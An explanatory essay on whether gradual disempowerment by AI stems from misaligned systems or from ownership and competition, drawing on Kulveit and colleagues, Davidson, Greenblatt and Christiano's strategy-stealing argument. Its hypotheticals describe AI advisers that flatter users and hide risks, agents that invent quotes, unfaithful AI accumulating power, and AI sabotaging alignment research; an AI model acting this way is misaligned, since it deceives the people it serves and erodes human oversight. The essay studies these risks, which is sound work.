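# Is structural disempowerment by AI a technical or a political-economic problem?

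## What structural disempowerment means and where the two camps disagree

Structural disempowerment by artificial intelligence (AI) is the loss of human influence over large social systems, mainly the economy, the state and culture, through the ordinary adoption of AI. Companies, governments and individuals hand work and decisions to AI systems because the systems handle them better or more cheaply. As these choices add up, people could have less say in how society runs, even if no AI system or person seizes power.

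Researchers disagree about the cause of structural disempowerment. One camp holds that people would lose influence because AI systems fail to serve those they act for, and that better-built systems would prevent the loss. The other attributes the loss to who owns the systems and what the owners gain by using them, and looks for remedies in ownership, law and organizing.

The best-known account of the process is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues published in January of that year. Earlier work on extreme risks from AI had mostly dealt with deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and new bioweapons, and with autonomous systems that abruptly turn against people. Kulveit and colleagues asked what might go wrong if neither happened. They published a conference version, *Position* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year.

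### The argument in six claims

In outline, Kulveit and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Large social systems such as governments and economies broadly produce what people want. Nothing makes this automatic.
2. Two things keep the systems in line with people's wishes: what people deliberately do, for example when they vote or choose what to buy, and the systems' dependence on human labor and thinking.
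3. If the systems come to depend less on human labor and thinking, both of these weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did, which widens the drift.
5. The systems affect one another. A company can turn economic power into influence over regulation, and then use the regulation to gain more economic power.
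6. If several systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. At the extreme they cannot feed or protect themselves.

The argument depends on AI replacing human work on a very large scale. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, has said the paper is largely about a long period of technological unemployment without breakthroughs in alignment or cooperation. He thinks that over such a period civilization would tend to serve people worse and worse, and that people would find this hard to resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the premise, arguing that gradual scenarios take uninterrupted technological progress for granted and leave out how a society shapes the technology it adopts. That is a fair objection to any confident forecast, but it does not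 address the two camps' main disagreement, which is about the link between how much society depends on people and how much influence they have.

### Explicit influence and implicit alignment

Explicit influence is what people do on purpose to steer a system, such as voting, buying or refusing to buy, and striking. Implicit alignment is the pressure on economies and states to serve people because these systems depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. This pressure can exist without anyone intending it. Kulveit and colleagues say its importance is hard to recognize because nobody has ever seen it absent.

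CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates disempowerment in the economy with an imaginary hammer manufacturer. Its customers exert explicit influence when they choose one hammer over another. The company also needs people to shape the heads, fit the handles and keep the accounts, so it has to pay wages they will accept and keep them fit to work. When a competitor buys robots and AI agents that do all of this at lower cost, the company dismisses its workers. Customers can still choose their hammers, but the former workers have less money to spend and can no longer put pressure on the company by withholding their labor.

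Citizens vote, and governments also need them as taxpayers, soldiers and police. Kulveit told CBS News that states which no longer need their citizens are less likely to be democratic, comparing them to today's oil states. Duvenaud adds that even a self-serving bureaucracy has had to keep some people healthy and content enough to run it, which has given those people some bargaining power.

*In culture*, readers and viewers choose what to pay attention to. But ideas have also needed living people to carry them. A doctrine that told its followers to stop eating would not last, because its followers would die. Tom Davidson, a researcher who also studies how small groups might use AI to seize power, considers this one of the paper's best points. He writes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that cultural evolution has so far been limited to what keeps people productive and alive, and that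 this limit will no longer apply once AI makes human labor obsolete. He still doubts that such a doctrine would win, because people would remain the audience, they have strong instincts against dying, and he expects them to hold most of the money.

Explicit influence and implicit alignment are closely linked. Workers choose to strike, but a strike hurts the employer only because the employer needs their work. A boycott needs customers with money to spend. Even elections rest partly on dependence, because rulers who need their citizens' cooperation have an extra reason to leave office when they lose. Replacing human labor could therefore make such deliberate acts less effective, even if people kept all their formal rights.

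Implicit alignment has never guaranteed decent treatment. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property and revoked rights, and that ideologies have driven people to genocide, but argue that those systems still relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, also acknowledges wars and pollution, but notes that the human population has become larger, richer and longer-lived. This record fits the theory, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the need for labor and how much from other causes, such as medicine or the vote.

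### How much people lose, and which people

Disempowerment is relative when the human share of influence falls while people's living conditions hold steady or improve. It is absolute when people can no longer obtain what they need.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a purely relative loss, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful influence over where civilization goes. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could go as far as extinction, because keeping humanity in good condition takes a substantial part of the world's resources.

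Duvenaud uses an analogy, which he admits is complicated, to explain how relative loss becomes absolute loss. Monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of them have human representatives who sincerely plead their case. These representatives cannot always pursue wealth as freely as humans without monkeys to look after, and over time they become a small and weak constituency. Governments and companies keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and rent then bankrupts them.

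It also matters whose influence disappears. Kulveit and colleagues write about humanity as a whole. Under power concentration, by contrast, a few humans keep control and most lose it. Together with the question of how much people lose, this gives four outcomes:

| | People remain materially secure | People cannot secure what they need |
|---|---|---|
| **All humans lose influence** | AI systems run a society in which people live well and decide nothing of importance | People lose food, land and protection, and nobody has the power to restore them |
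| **Most lose influence to a few** | Most people live on payments that a small group of owners and officials could stop | The small group prospers while everyone else loses their means of living |

The first row is hard to define because humanity has no central authority and no agreed goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes treating control at this scale as humanity's collective capacity to set, and reset, the goals that determine its future. Many local decisions to delegate can gradually erode that capacity, even though each decision is often sensible.

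A measure of humanity's total influence can also hide the second row completely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong and effective influence) but doesn't specify how that influence is distributed among people. Suppose AI systems take a tenth of all influence and ten thousand people hold nearly all the rest. Humanity would score about 0.9, even though almost everyone alive would have lost nearly all their influence.

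In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales distinguishes domination, in which someone holds illegitimate power over another; incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build a good daily life; and disenfranchisement, in which humans lose influence over the shape of civilization. He writes about AI systems that actively seize power, but the terms also apply to structural disempowerment. By his definition, even a single human dictator's whims count as human influence, so if one dictator ruled the world with an army of AI systems, nearly everyone would be dominated but humanity would not be disenfranchised.

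Much of the dispute about causes depends on which row of the table a writer has in mind, "most people" or "all humans". Davidson accepts that ordinary citizens could lose out to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials, but he sees little reason for that small group to lose control too, unless their AI systems fail them. If rich AI owners still control their systems while workers have no bargaining power, that is disempowerment in progress under the first meaning and evidence against it under the second. The remedies differ as well. Wider ownership may help where a few people have kept control, but it would do much less where the owners no longer control what they own.

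Duvenaud has conceded that perhaps the paper should have included human power grabs. He adds that the slower the change, the harder it is to tell a selfish one from an effort to grow before competitors do, and asks whether founding a company or a political party would count as a power grab.

People also disagree about whether a relative loss of influence is a harm. The question arises with every handoff, meaning whenever people let AI systems make decisions without effective human review. Davidson thinks a handoff to well-aligned systems could increase people's effective control, since the systems would be more competent and less selfish than human officials. 80,000 Hours allows that some versions might look like a utopia, but worries about those that people drift into and few would endorse. This part of the disagreement depends on whether people value influence for its own sake or for what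 it gets them, so evidence about AI cannot settle it.

### Single-single alignment and the alignment tax

The word "alignment" in the phrase "implicit alignment" describes economies and states. AI researchers more often use it to mean that an AI system does what somebody intends it to do.

Single-single alignment is the simplest case, in which one AI system reliably does what one principal wants. A principal is the person or organization the system acts for.

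For example, a household might ask an AI agent to find it a mortgage. An aligned agent would look for the best terms and explain the drawbacks. A misaligned agent might pick a loan that only looks cheap, or invent a quote to finish the task.

The definition leaves open who the principal is. If a bank tells its agent to sell the household an expensive mortgage and the agent does so, the bank has achieved single-single alignment, even though the household may be worse off than before.

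The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance from using a faithful AI instead of an unfaithful one. If a faithful agent charges $110 for work that an unfaithful agent does for $100, the tax is 10 percent. Slower work and time spent on checking also count. A company under pressure has a reason to put up with the unfaithful agent if the tax is high, but not if it is zero.

### The two diagnoses

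Under the technical diagnosis, people lose influence because AI systems fail to serve the people they act for. For example, an AI adviser may flatter its user and play down bad news, or a system that runs a public service may pursue a target that no longer tracks what the public needs. People then lose control of events without understanding why, and this can happen to owners and heads of government too. The matching response is a design remedy, which changes how developers build or train AI systems. Davidson leans toward this diagnosis on the loss of influence by all humans. So does the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Duvenaud reports his objection that an agent aligned to one person or organization will at some point start working on the problem of disempowerment for its principal. Davidson also sees a similarity to an older scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in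 which moderately misaligned systems push humanity aside without any sudden revolt.

Under the political-economic diagnosis, people lose influence because of who owns AI and what incentives the owners have, even if the AI systems work exactly as their owners wish. A company replaces its staff because it is profitable, and a government that can raise its revenue from AI profits has less need to please voters. The matching response is an institutional remedy, meaning a change to ownership, law, taxation or collective bargaining. This diagnosis has an ownership version and a competition version.

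The ownership version treats concentrated ownership or command of AI as the decisive cause. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine lean toward it in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. The competition version treats rivalry between firms and between states as decisive, whoever owns the AI. Kulveit and colleagues lean toward this version. They argue that decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement eventually lose their place to those who don't. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, also rejects the technical diagnosis. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he expects people to give up more and more power voluntarily, in a vicious cycle, even if developers align AI to its user and developer.

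The hammer manufacturer example shows how the ownership and competition versions differ. If the workers had owned the company, they would still have faced the same competitor with the same robots, and might well have had to automate their own jobs, as the competition version predicts. But they would also have collected the profits afterwards, and according to the ownership version, that makes the decisive difference to how much influence they keep.

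Kulveit and colleagues belong partly to each camp, since they call for both new technical research and new policy. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, their design proposals include AI systems that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent a person's interests while remaining competitive. Their institutional proposals include rules requiring human oversight, progressive taxes on AI revenue, and stronger democratic procedures. They also propose indicators of how much influence humans and AI systems each hold, which either camp could use.

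"Gradual Disempowerment" states in its executive summary that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, and that methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient". In a later exchange with critics, Duvenaud, a co-author, agreed that this kind of alignment might be sufficient after all, and suggested that gradual disempowerment may be a subset or an extension of the alignment problem. The main question for him is how hard it would be for rivals to coordinate, even when each has a faithful AI to help.

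## What would make one cause the root

People on both sides of this dispute say they have found the root of structural disempowerment and that the other side is treating symptoms. "Root" has at least three meanings here, and whether a side is right can depend on which one is meant.

### Three senses of "root"

The "root" cause can mean the cause whose removal alone would stop the loss of influence, the cause that produces the other causes, or the cause that people can change most easily.

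Imagine a company that sells an AI financial adviser it trained on customer ratings. Customers rate good news more highly, so the adviser plays down risks. Customers then take out loans they would have refused if they had understood the risks.

If the company retrained the adviser to be honest and nothing else changed, customers would get back control of their finances. The technical diagnosis is therefore right in the removal sense. But the adviser flatters people because flattery sells subscriptions, so the political-economic diagnosis is right in the origin sense. The cost sense could favor either diagnosis. Retraining might take an engineer two weeks, or it might take years of research, in which case a law making sellers liable for bad advice could be cheaper.

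In the removal sense, which cause is the root also depends on how long the improvement has to last. If the honest adviser loses subscribers, the company may bring back the flattering one a year later. Someone who wants to stop the harm this month will blame the training, while someone who wants to stop it for good may blame the business model.

A problem's remedy need not be of the same kind as its cause. In the example, a liability law would be an institutional remedy for a technical fault. The reverse is also possible. If only a few companies could afford the data centers that strong AI needs, researchers who got the same AI to run on a home computer would spread control of it to millions of people without any change in the law.

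Medicine has familiar cases of this mismatch. People with phenylketonuria inherit an inability to break down a common component of protein, and doctors treat them with a special diet. Lewontin (1974) argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that even if genes account for all the differences in a trait within a population, a simple environmental change could alter the trait completely.

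Sometimes no single cause is the root in the removal sense. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* lists four conditions for a person or group to be in control. They must be able to set and revise goals, and must have a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting. They also need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and helpers or tools whose goals agree sufficiently with their own. Faithful AI mainly supplies that agreement and money and legal rights supply much of the capacity, so someone who lacks both will not regain control by getting only one back.

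### Changing one thing at a time

To help separate the diagnoses, we can imagine two changes, each made from the same starting point, and compare people's influence before and after each one. The first change makes every AI system faithful to its principal but leaves ownership and incentives as they are. The second leaves the AI systems as they are but changes who owns them and what the owners gain by using them.

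If the root cause is the one whose removal solves the problem, the technical diagnosis implies that making AI faithful would restore human influence, while changing ownership and incentives would barely affect it. The political-economic diagnosis implies the opposite. Either result may depend on whether we measure the influence of most people or of humanity as a whole.

Ownership and incentives can also change separately, which helps distinguish the ownership version from the competition version. The hammer manufacturer's workers could take over the company while its competitors carried on as before, or its owners could stay in place while all hammer makers agreed to limit the pace of automation. The takeover should have the larger effect if the ownership version is right, and the agreement should if the competition version is right.

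If we imagine making AI faithful while leaving incentives unchanged, we also have to assume either that faithful AI costs about the same as unfaithful AI or that everyone uses it anyway. Otherwise, if the alignment tax is high, companies under pressure will go on using unfaithful systems. The thought experiment may then test whether companies would adopt faithful AI rather than what it would do for people once adopted.

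In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Winner (1980) recounts an early thought experiment in which ownership changes but the machines stay the same. Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, proposed it in 1872 while arguing against anarchists who wanted to abolish all authority. He asked his readers to imagine that a revolution had already given the land and the machinery to the workers. In a cotton mill, the steam engine would still require regular hours, and somebody would still have to coordinate the many steps of turning cotton into thread. Workers would have to obey, whoever owned the mill. Engels concluded that the automatic machinery of a big factory was more despotic than small capitalists had ever been.

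Engels was considering authority inside the mill. His comparison leaves out that workers who owned the mill would also have received the profits and could have chosen their managers. Winner notes that Engels treated the effect on society at large as a separate question. The same change of ownership can therefore look like a failure or a success, depending on which kind of influence one considers.

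LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes three sources of misalignment in a way that fits the thought experiment. An AI system may have the wrong objective, its principals may be unable to observe or verify what it does, or it may serve some people at the expense of others. Better engineering can correct objectives and make behavior easier to check, but whom the system serves depends more on ownership and law.

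According to LaCroix, progress on one of these problems does not guarantee progress on the others, although each can make the others worse. His example is predictive policing, where developers train systems on biased arrest records. These records are a poor measure of crime and make flaws in the data hard to see. The communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the system.

LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance and not of engineering alone. His division of alignment into three problems supports only the claim that engineering alone is not enough. The division separates an AI system's objective from the question of whom it serves, and solving either problem does not make up for failing at the other. LaCroix also argues that institutions determine how developers set objectives and who evaluates the results. That is a claim about the origin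 of misalignment, and it could be true even if changing the institutions today would not repair the AI systems they have already produced.

### When the causes interact

Nobody can run this thought experiment on a real society, but invented numbers can show what kinds of answer are possible. Suppose that the influence of ordinary people runs from 0 to 100 and that the four combinations of AI and ownership have these results:

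| | Narrow ownership | Broad ownership |
|---|---|---|
| **Unfaithful AI** | 10 | 25 |
| **Faithful AI** | 30 | 90 |

From a baseline of 10 points, faithful AI alone adds 20 and broad ownership alone adds 15. Together they add 80, so 45 of those points require both changes. This could happen if people benefit from faithful AI mostly when they own some of it, and benefit little from owning AI that doesn't do what they want. If "stopping the loss" means keeping at least 50 points, neither cause is the root in the removal sense.

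The share of the missing 80 points due to unfaithful AI depends on which change comes first. If AI becomes faithful first, that adds 20 points, a quarter of the total, and broad ownership then adds 60. If ownership becomes broad first, that adds 15 points, and faithful AI then adds 65, about 81 percent of the total.

Averaging over the two orders gives faithful AI 42.5 points and broad ownership 37.5. Economists call this average the Shapley value. It might be a fair way to divide a bill, but it doesn't describe the effect of any change people could make. In this example, faithful AI adds either 20 points or 65, depending on the order.

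In the best case, influence is 90. It falls to 25 without faithful AI and to 30 without broad ownership. Each camp can therefore truthfully say that most of the gain disappears without its remedy, but the two losses add up to 125 points, more than the total gain of 80.

Much of the dispute follows this pattern. Kulveit and colleagues write that aligning individual AI systems is not sufficient, meaning that faithful AI would leave people badly off if everything else stayed the same. That could be true even if faithful AI is indispensable, and even if it would bring the larger gain once institutions have changed. Similarly, showing that worker-owned companies would do badly with deceptive AI does not show that honest AI would be enough under the present owners.

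It is possible to assign shares of blame when each change has the same effect regardless of the other. The effects are then additive, as in this second invented example:

| | Narrow ownership | Broad ownership |
|---|---|---|
| **Unfaithful AI** | 10 | 20 |
| **Faithful AI** | 50 | 60 |

Here faithful AI adds 40 points under either kind of ownership, and broad ownership adds 10 points with either kind of AI, so unfaithful AI accounts for 80 percent of the loss and narrow ownership for 20 percent. If 50 points are enough, unfaithful AI is also the root in the removal sense. The political-economic diagnosis could still be correct in the cost sense. If faithful AI cost $10 billion and broad ownership $1 billion, a billion dollars would add 4 points if spent on faithful AI and 10 if spent on broad ownership.

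Lewontin explains the difference with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks measures their contributions. But if one mixes mortar while the other lays bricks, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick makes no sense. He was criticizing attempts to divide human traits into a share due to genes and a share due to environment. Geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by dividing up the differences between people instead of the traits themselves. Lewontin replied that the resulting shares describe only one population at one time, because they depend on which genes and environments are common in it.

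The same difficulty affects evidence about AI, because researchers can observe only the combinations that exist. Suppose a researcher studies societies that all have narrow ownership and differ only in their AI. In the first table, influence in these societies ranges from 10 to 30, and AI explains all of the variation. A second researcher, comparing societies that all have faithful AI and differ only in ownership, would find a range from 30 to 90 and attribute all of the variation to ownership. Each conclusion would be correct for the societies studied but wrong as a generalization.

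Fixing one cause can also make the other more important. In the first table, the gap between narrow and broad ownership is 15 points with unfaithful AI and 60 with faithful AI, so design remedies that fully succeeded would quadruple what is at stake in the dispute over ownership. Lewontin similarly points out that removing one source of variation, whether genes or environment, can increase the total variation.

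A change can even help in one setting and do harm in another. Lewontin plots data on the survival of fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures. Many of the lines cross, so the type that survives better at one temperature survives worse at another. Faithful AI could have mixed effects too. If a ruler wants to shut citizens out of politics, a faithful surveillance system might reduce their influence from 10 points to 5, while an unreliable one would have left them with more. Under democratic command, the same system might serve them well.

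Nobody knows whether the real pattern is closer to the first table or the second. Lewontin considers it a prejudice to assume additive effects for the sake of simplicity. He adds that finding little interaction over a narrow range of conditions does not rule out a large one over a wider range. He proposes studying the outcome of each combination directly instead. For AI, that means asking what a particular change would do from a particular starting point. That question can have a clear answer even if blame cannot be clearly divided between the causes. In the first table, a society with unfaithful AI and narrow ownership gains 20 points from fixing the AI first and 15 from broadening ownership first. If ownership is already broad, fixing the AI gains 65.

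### Technological determinism and its critics

If "root" means origin, the question leads to an older debate about whether technology shapes society or society shapes technology. Strong technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. In the weaker form, society also influences technology, but technology has the larger role.

A strong determinist could argue that AI itself produces the conditions that the political-economic diagnosis blames. Few companies can afford to train advanced systems, which concentrates ownership, and the advantages of AI are so large that nobody wants to fall behind, which intensifies rivalry. On the opposing view, powerful people and institutions choose technologies that suit them, and companies build flattering or opaque AI because their owners profit from it.

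Winner thinks each view is right about some technologies. One of his cases, Cyrus McCormick II's reaper factory in Chicago, supports the social explanation. In the mid-1880s the factory installed pneumatic molding machines at an estimated cost of $500,000. They made worse castings at higher cost than the old process, and the company abandoned them after three years. But unskilled workers could operate them, and by then McCormick had used them to destroy the union of skilled molders. The machines' properties alone would not explain why he bought them.

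The mechanical tomato harvester is a harder case because nobody seems to have intended its main social effect. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picked tomatoes in a single pass, saving about five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could justify. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although production rose. By the late 1970s mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

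Winner attributes the outcome partly to decades of agricultural research that tended to favor large agribusiness. Economic power shaped the research, which produced a machine that increased that power. In a loop like this, there may be no root in the sense of an origin, because the starting point depends on how far back one looks. People could still interrupt the loop at either point, for example by funding research for small farms or by limiting how large farms use the machines.

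Some technologies allow much less choice. Winner argues that an atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command under any political system because it is too destructive to risk unpredictable use. For such technologies, the important decision is whether to have them at all. Other technologies are flexible, and their design details can favor one group or another. Winner adds that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before investments and habits make their choices hard to reverse.

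This distinction raises a possibility that neither diagnosis covers well. Perhaps any AI that replaces most human work weakens implicit alignment, however faithful the AI is and whoever owns it. Design and ownership would still affect how people live, but people could keep their bargaining power as workers only by limiting how much work they hand over to AI. Whether AI is flexible in this respect is a separate question from whether developers can make it faithful.

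A more modest determinism relies on competition. People can reject a technology, but a state or company that does so may lose to rivals if the technology brings a large military or economic advantage. On this view, choices matter a great deal for one company over a few years but much less for the whole world over several decades. Technology appears to follow its own path because rivals eliminate those who leave it. The version of the political-economic diagnosis that blames competition rests on the same reasoning, so its supporters can accept that the path is hard to leave without treating AI as the original cause.

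In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, as essentially deterministic. He objects that their feedback loops only make things worse. Job losses, for example, might provoke protests that lead to restrictions on AI, but the scenarios give little space to such reactions and show people mainly as onlookers while society moves toward catastrophe.

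Jedlička argues that history makes this unlikely. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have bargained and gone on strike over AI. He can imagine organized movements against AI opposed by a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on it. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could disrupt society enough to redirect the technology before it arrives, and he calls this a "social singularity".

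These examples show that people resist, but not that their resistance succeeds. Jedlička himself says that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also allows that a gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

The best reply to the charge of determinism is that Kulveit and colleagues base their account on incentives. Jedlička quotes their phrase about "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also describes them as attributing the drift of economies, cultures and states to incentives. A company that dismisses its workers because a competitor has done so is responding to a market, and markets depend on laws that people can change. The technology makes the dismissals possible but, on this account, not inevitable.

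Kulveit and colleagues also have a partial answer on resistance, which is that strikes and revolts would lose force as employers and rulers needed people less. Jedlička acknowledges that they consider a possible revolution and expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it, but he finds their treatment of it peripheral.

Their answer is convincing for a society in which AI has already replaced most human work. It applies less to the years before, when employers still depend on the people they plan to replace. Jedlička notes that many of the people now affected are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than displaced workers were in the past. Much therefore depends on whether people recognize the threat and act while withholding their work would still hurt employers.

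## The case that faithful AI systems would keep humans in control

The main argument for the technical diagnosis is that people with truly faithful AI would see a loss of influence coming and prevent it. Greenblatt made this argument in comments on the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues. In outline:

1. People can have AI that truly serves them, at a low alignment tax.
2. Such AI warns them when they are about to lose influence.
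3. People who have power want to keep it, so they act on the warning.
4. Therefore, at least some humans keep control.

Greenblatt argues that total disempowerment of the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe becomes implausible if developers achieve what premise 1 describes, but he does not predict that they will.

In support of premise 2, he expects people to ask their AI systems what would happen under different ways of running a company or a government, and to choose another way if the answer is that all humans would lose power. He finds it hard to believe that people with capable, faithful advisers would never ask them this.

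Premise 3 relies on self-interest. Suppose a company's directors consider putting an AI in permanent charge, with a mission they cannot change later. Greenblatt expects nearly all of them to see that they would lose their position. Some people might still be deceived or careless, but the conclusion only requires that others are not.

The argument is older than the 2025 paper. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch told stories of automated companies that gradually stop serving anyone. He attributed this largely to competition. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that the AI systems in these stories were not aligned with their owners. Christiano asked why a faithful AI chief executive would not tell the board where things were heading. He added that if food and oxygen were running out, a faithful AI should put as much effort into securing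 them as other systems put into building factories.

Christiano considers it a standard case of misalignment when an AI keeps its principal content from day to day while drifting away from what the principal really wants. By this standard, an AI that let its principal lose control without a warning would not be faithful, so premise 2 follows almost directly from premise 1, but premise 1 becomes harder to satisfy. Kosoy pointed out that aligned AI may have to compete with unaligned AI already in use, so safety must not reduce its capability. She suspected that this requirement could not be fully met and that aligned systems would need a significant head start. Kulveit doubts that anyone is seriously trying to align today's AI systems with individual people.

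### How strategy-stealing works

A warning is useful only if people can act on it, and Paul Christiano argues that they can in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory. In some symmetrical games, an extra move can never hurt a player. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy.

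Christiano's assumption is that whatever an unfaithful AI could do to gain long-term influence, people with the same resources could do about equally well. Suppose that an AI serving nobody controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control 99 percent:

1. Divide the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI.
2. The AI looks for the best way to increase its share and decides to build chip factories.
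3. Each human group has a faithful AI that is just as capable, so it can build chip factories too.
4. All hundred parties grow at the same rate. The AI still has 1 percent at the end, and humans still have 99 percent.

The groups don't have to agree with one another or know yet what they want. They can accumulate resources now and decide later how to use them. This is why Greenblatt thinks humans could keep control even without much coordination.

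The assumption can fail in several ways. In one that Christiano considers, people care about other things besides long-term influence. Suppose the AI starts with 1 unit of resources and humans with 99. If the AI invests everything and humans invest only a tenth, the AI ends up with about 9 percent of the influence instead of 1 percent. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss and notes that a majority could recover some of it, for example by taxing savers. Calling the loss one-time is reasonable if people set aside a tenth at the start and let it grow. But if they consume most of their returns every year, the AI will keep gaining on them.

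The alignment tax raises the same question of whether the burden is one-time or ongoing. One of Greenblatt's critics asked him to imagine two rival teams of humans and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible within a week. Team B gives the same order but insists that its humans stay in charge. The critic predicted that Team A would survive, but its humans would no longer be in power.

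Greenblatt replied with a modified version in which the teams are AI companies and B starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If developers have solved alignment, B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does and still let its humans decide how to use the results. B then has nearly a 50 percent chance of winning, even if the winner takes everything.

If developers have not solved alignment, B might delay for a month to work on it. B then wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens in a third of cases. Greenblatt gives the month of work an even chance of success, so B wins with its humans in charge in a sixth of cases. That is a third of the earlier chance, but he expects B to need the delay only once. He sees this as a crux because he thinks his critic assumes that alignment work would keep slowing B down.

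In a hypothetical example, humans hold 99 of 100 units and unfaithful AI holds the other one. If humans lose a tenth of their units once, they have 89.1 left, which is still 98.9 percent of the total. If instead faithful AI earns 9 percent a year and unfaithful AI earns 10 percent, the unfaithful AI catches up with humanity after about 500 years. With returns of 90 and 100 percent, it catches up after only about 90 years. A small permanent tax on faithful AI could therefore be harmless for a long time in an economy like today's but dangerous in one that AI has made grow much faster.

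### When people cannot copy the strategy

AI could use some strategies that people can't. For example, an AI that doesn't need air or food could release a bioweapon without endangering itself. Greenblatt therefore limits his claim to a world in which people have protected themselves against such weapons. He is optimistic that they could do so within a year or two of having vastly superhuman AI, but acknowledges that things could go very badly before then.

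The ability to copy a rival's attack can also be useless if the rival strikes first. According to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, developers who solve alignment will probably use it to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that follows human orders, and such systems will then spread. Their owners would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would do better if everyone held back, but each has a reason to attack. The first to attack would probably win, leaving no second round in which to retaliate. The essay calls this scenario frighteningly likely, though not inevitable.

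Even with equal resources, a player who cares more about avoiding disaster can lose. One critic of Christiano's assumption shows this with a two-player game. Player A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and mutual ruin at 0. Player B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0.

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives A a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of ruining both players. If A passes, B gets the same three options. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

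B would press, because pressing is worth 1.8 to B (60 percent of 3) and passing is worth only 1.5. For A, pressing is worth 1.8, passing is worth 1.2 because B will then press, and surrendering is worth 2. So A surrenders, although it had the same moves as B and could have used them first. Strategy-stealing works when one side's loss is always the other's gain, but in this game both can lose. People who want the planet to remain habitable could be in A's position when they face an AI that doesn't care whether it does.

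Finally, a strategy may be too complex for people to understand. A faithful AI could wait until its principal understands each step, but it might then fall far behind its rivals. Or it could act first, and the principal would have to trust it without being able to check. Critics of strategy-stealing see a basic tension between respecting what people want now and competing successfully in the long run.

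### Davidson's dilemma

Davidson reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He says the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment fall into two groups. In one, AI is misaligned, so the scenario is a case of the alignment problem. In the other, AI serves its principals well, but a small number of people end up with most of the power. He therefore treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at misalignment and power concentration, not as an important separate risk.

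He does think that moderately misaligned AI could create a distinctive problem. Such systems would be less than fully truthful and would represent people's interests poorly, though they would not seek power. Competition could still push people to rely on them.

But Davidson suspects that moderate misalignment would not last. People would assign millions of superintelligent AI systems to alignment research for years, and these would think more than 100 times as fast as humans. Systems aligned well enough to make some progress could make their successors better aligned, and those could make further progress. If the systems were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the danger would come from power-seeking AI instead. One exception he allows is that researchers solve the technical problem but society chooses not to make AI truthful or loyal to people's interests.

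That exception is a problem for the technical diagnosis, because engineers would already have done their part. The remaining causes would be what customers want and what companies gain by providing it.

Davidson accepts that all humans could lose power even if developers solved alignment, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The probability he would give it therefore depends on how likely those outcomes are. If they had a combined probability of 30 percent, for example, his guess would imply 3 percent. The guess comes from notes that he calls very rough and wrote after a couple of days with the paper.

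Kulveit replied that the dilemma depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible, he thinks gradual disempowerment can happen without misalignment or power concentration. If it means that AI does what humanity would want on ideal reflection, he agrees with Davidson, because such AI would have solved the problem by definition. Davidson answered that even under the first definition, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

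The other half of the dilemma supports much of the political-economic diagnosis. If developers solve alignment and most people still lose their influence to a few owners and officials, then unfaithful AI is, by assumption, not the cause. Solving alignment would not have been enough to preserve most people's influence, which is what the political-economic camp claims.

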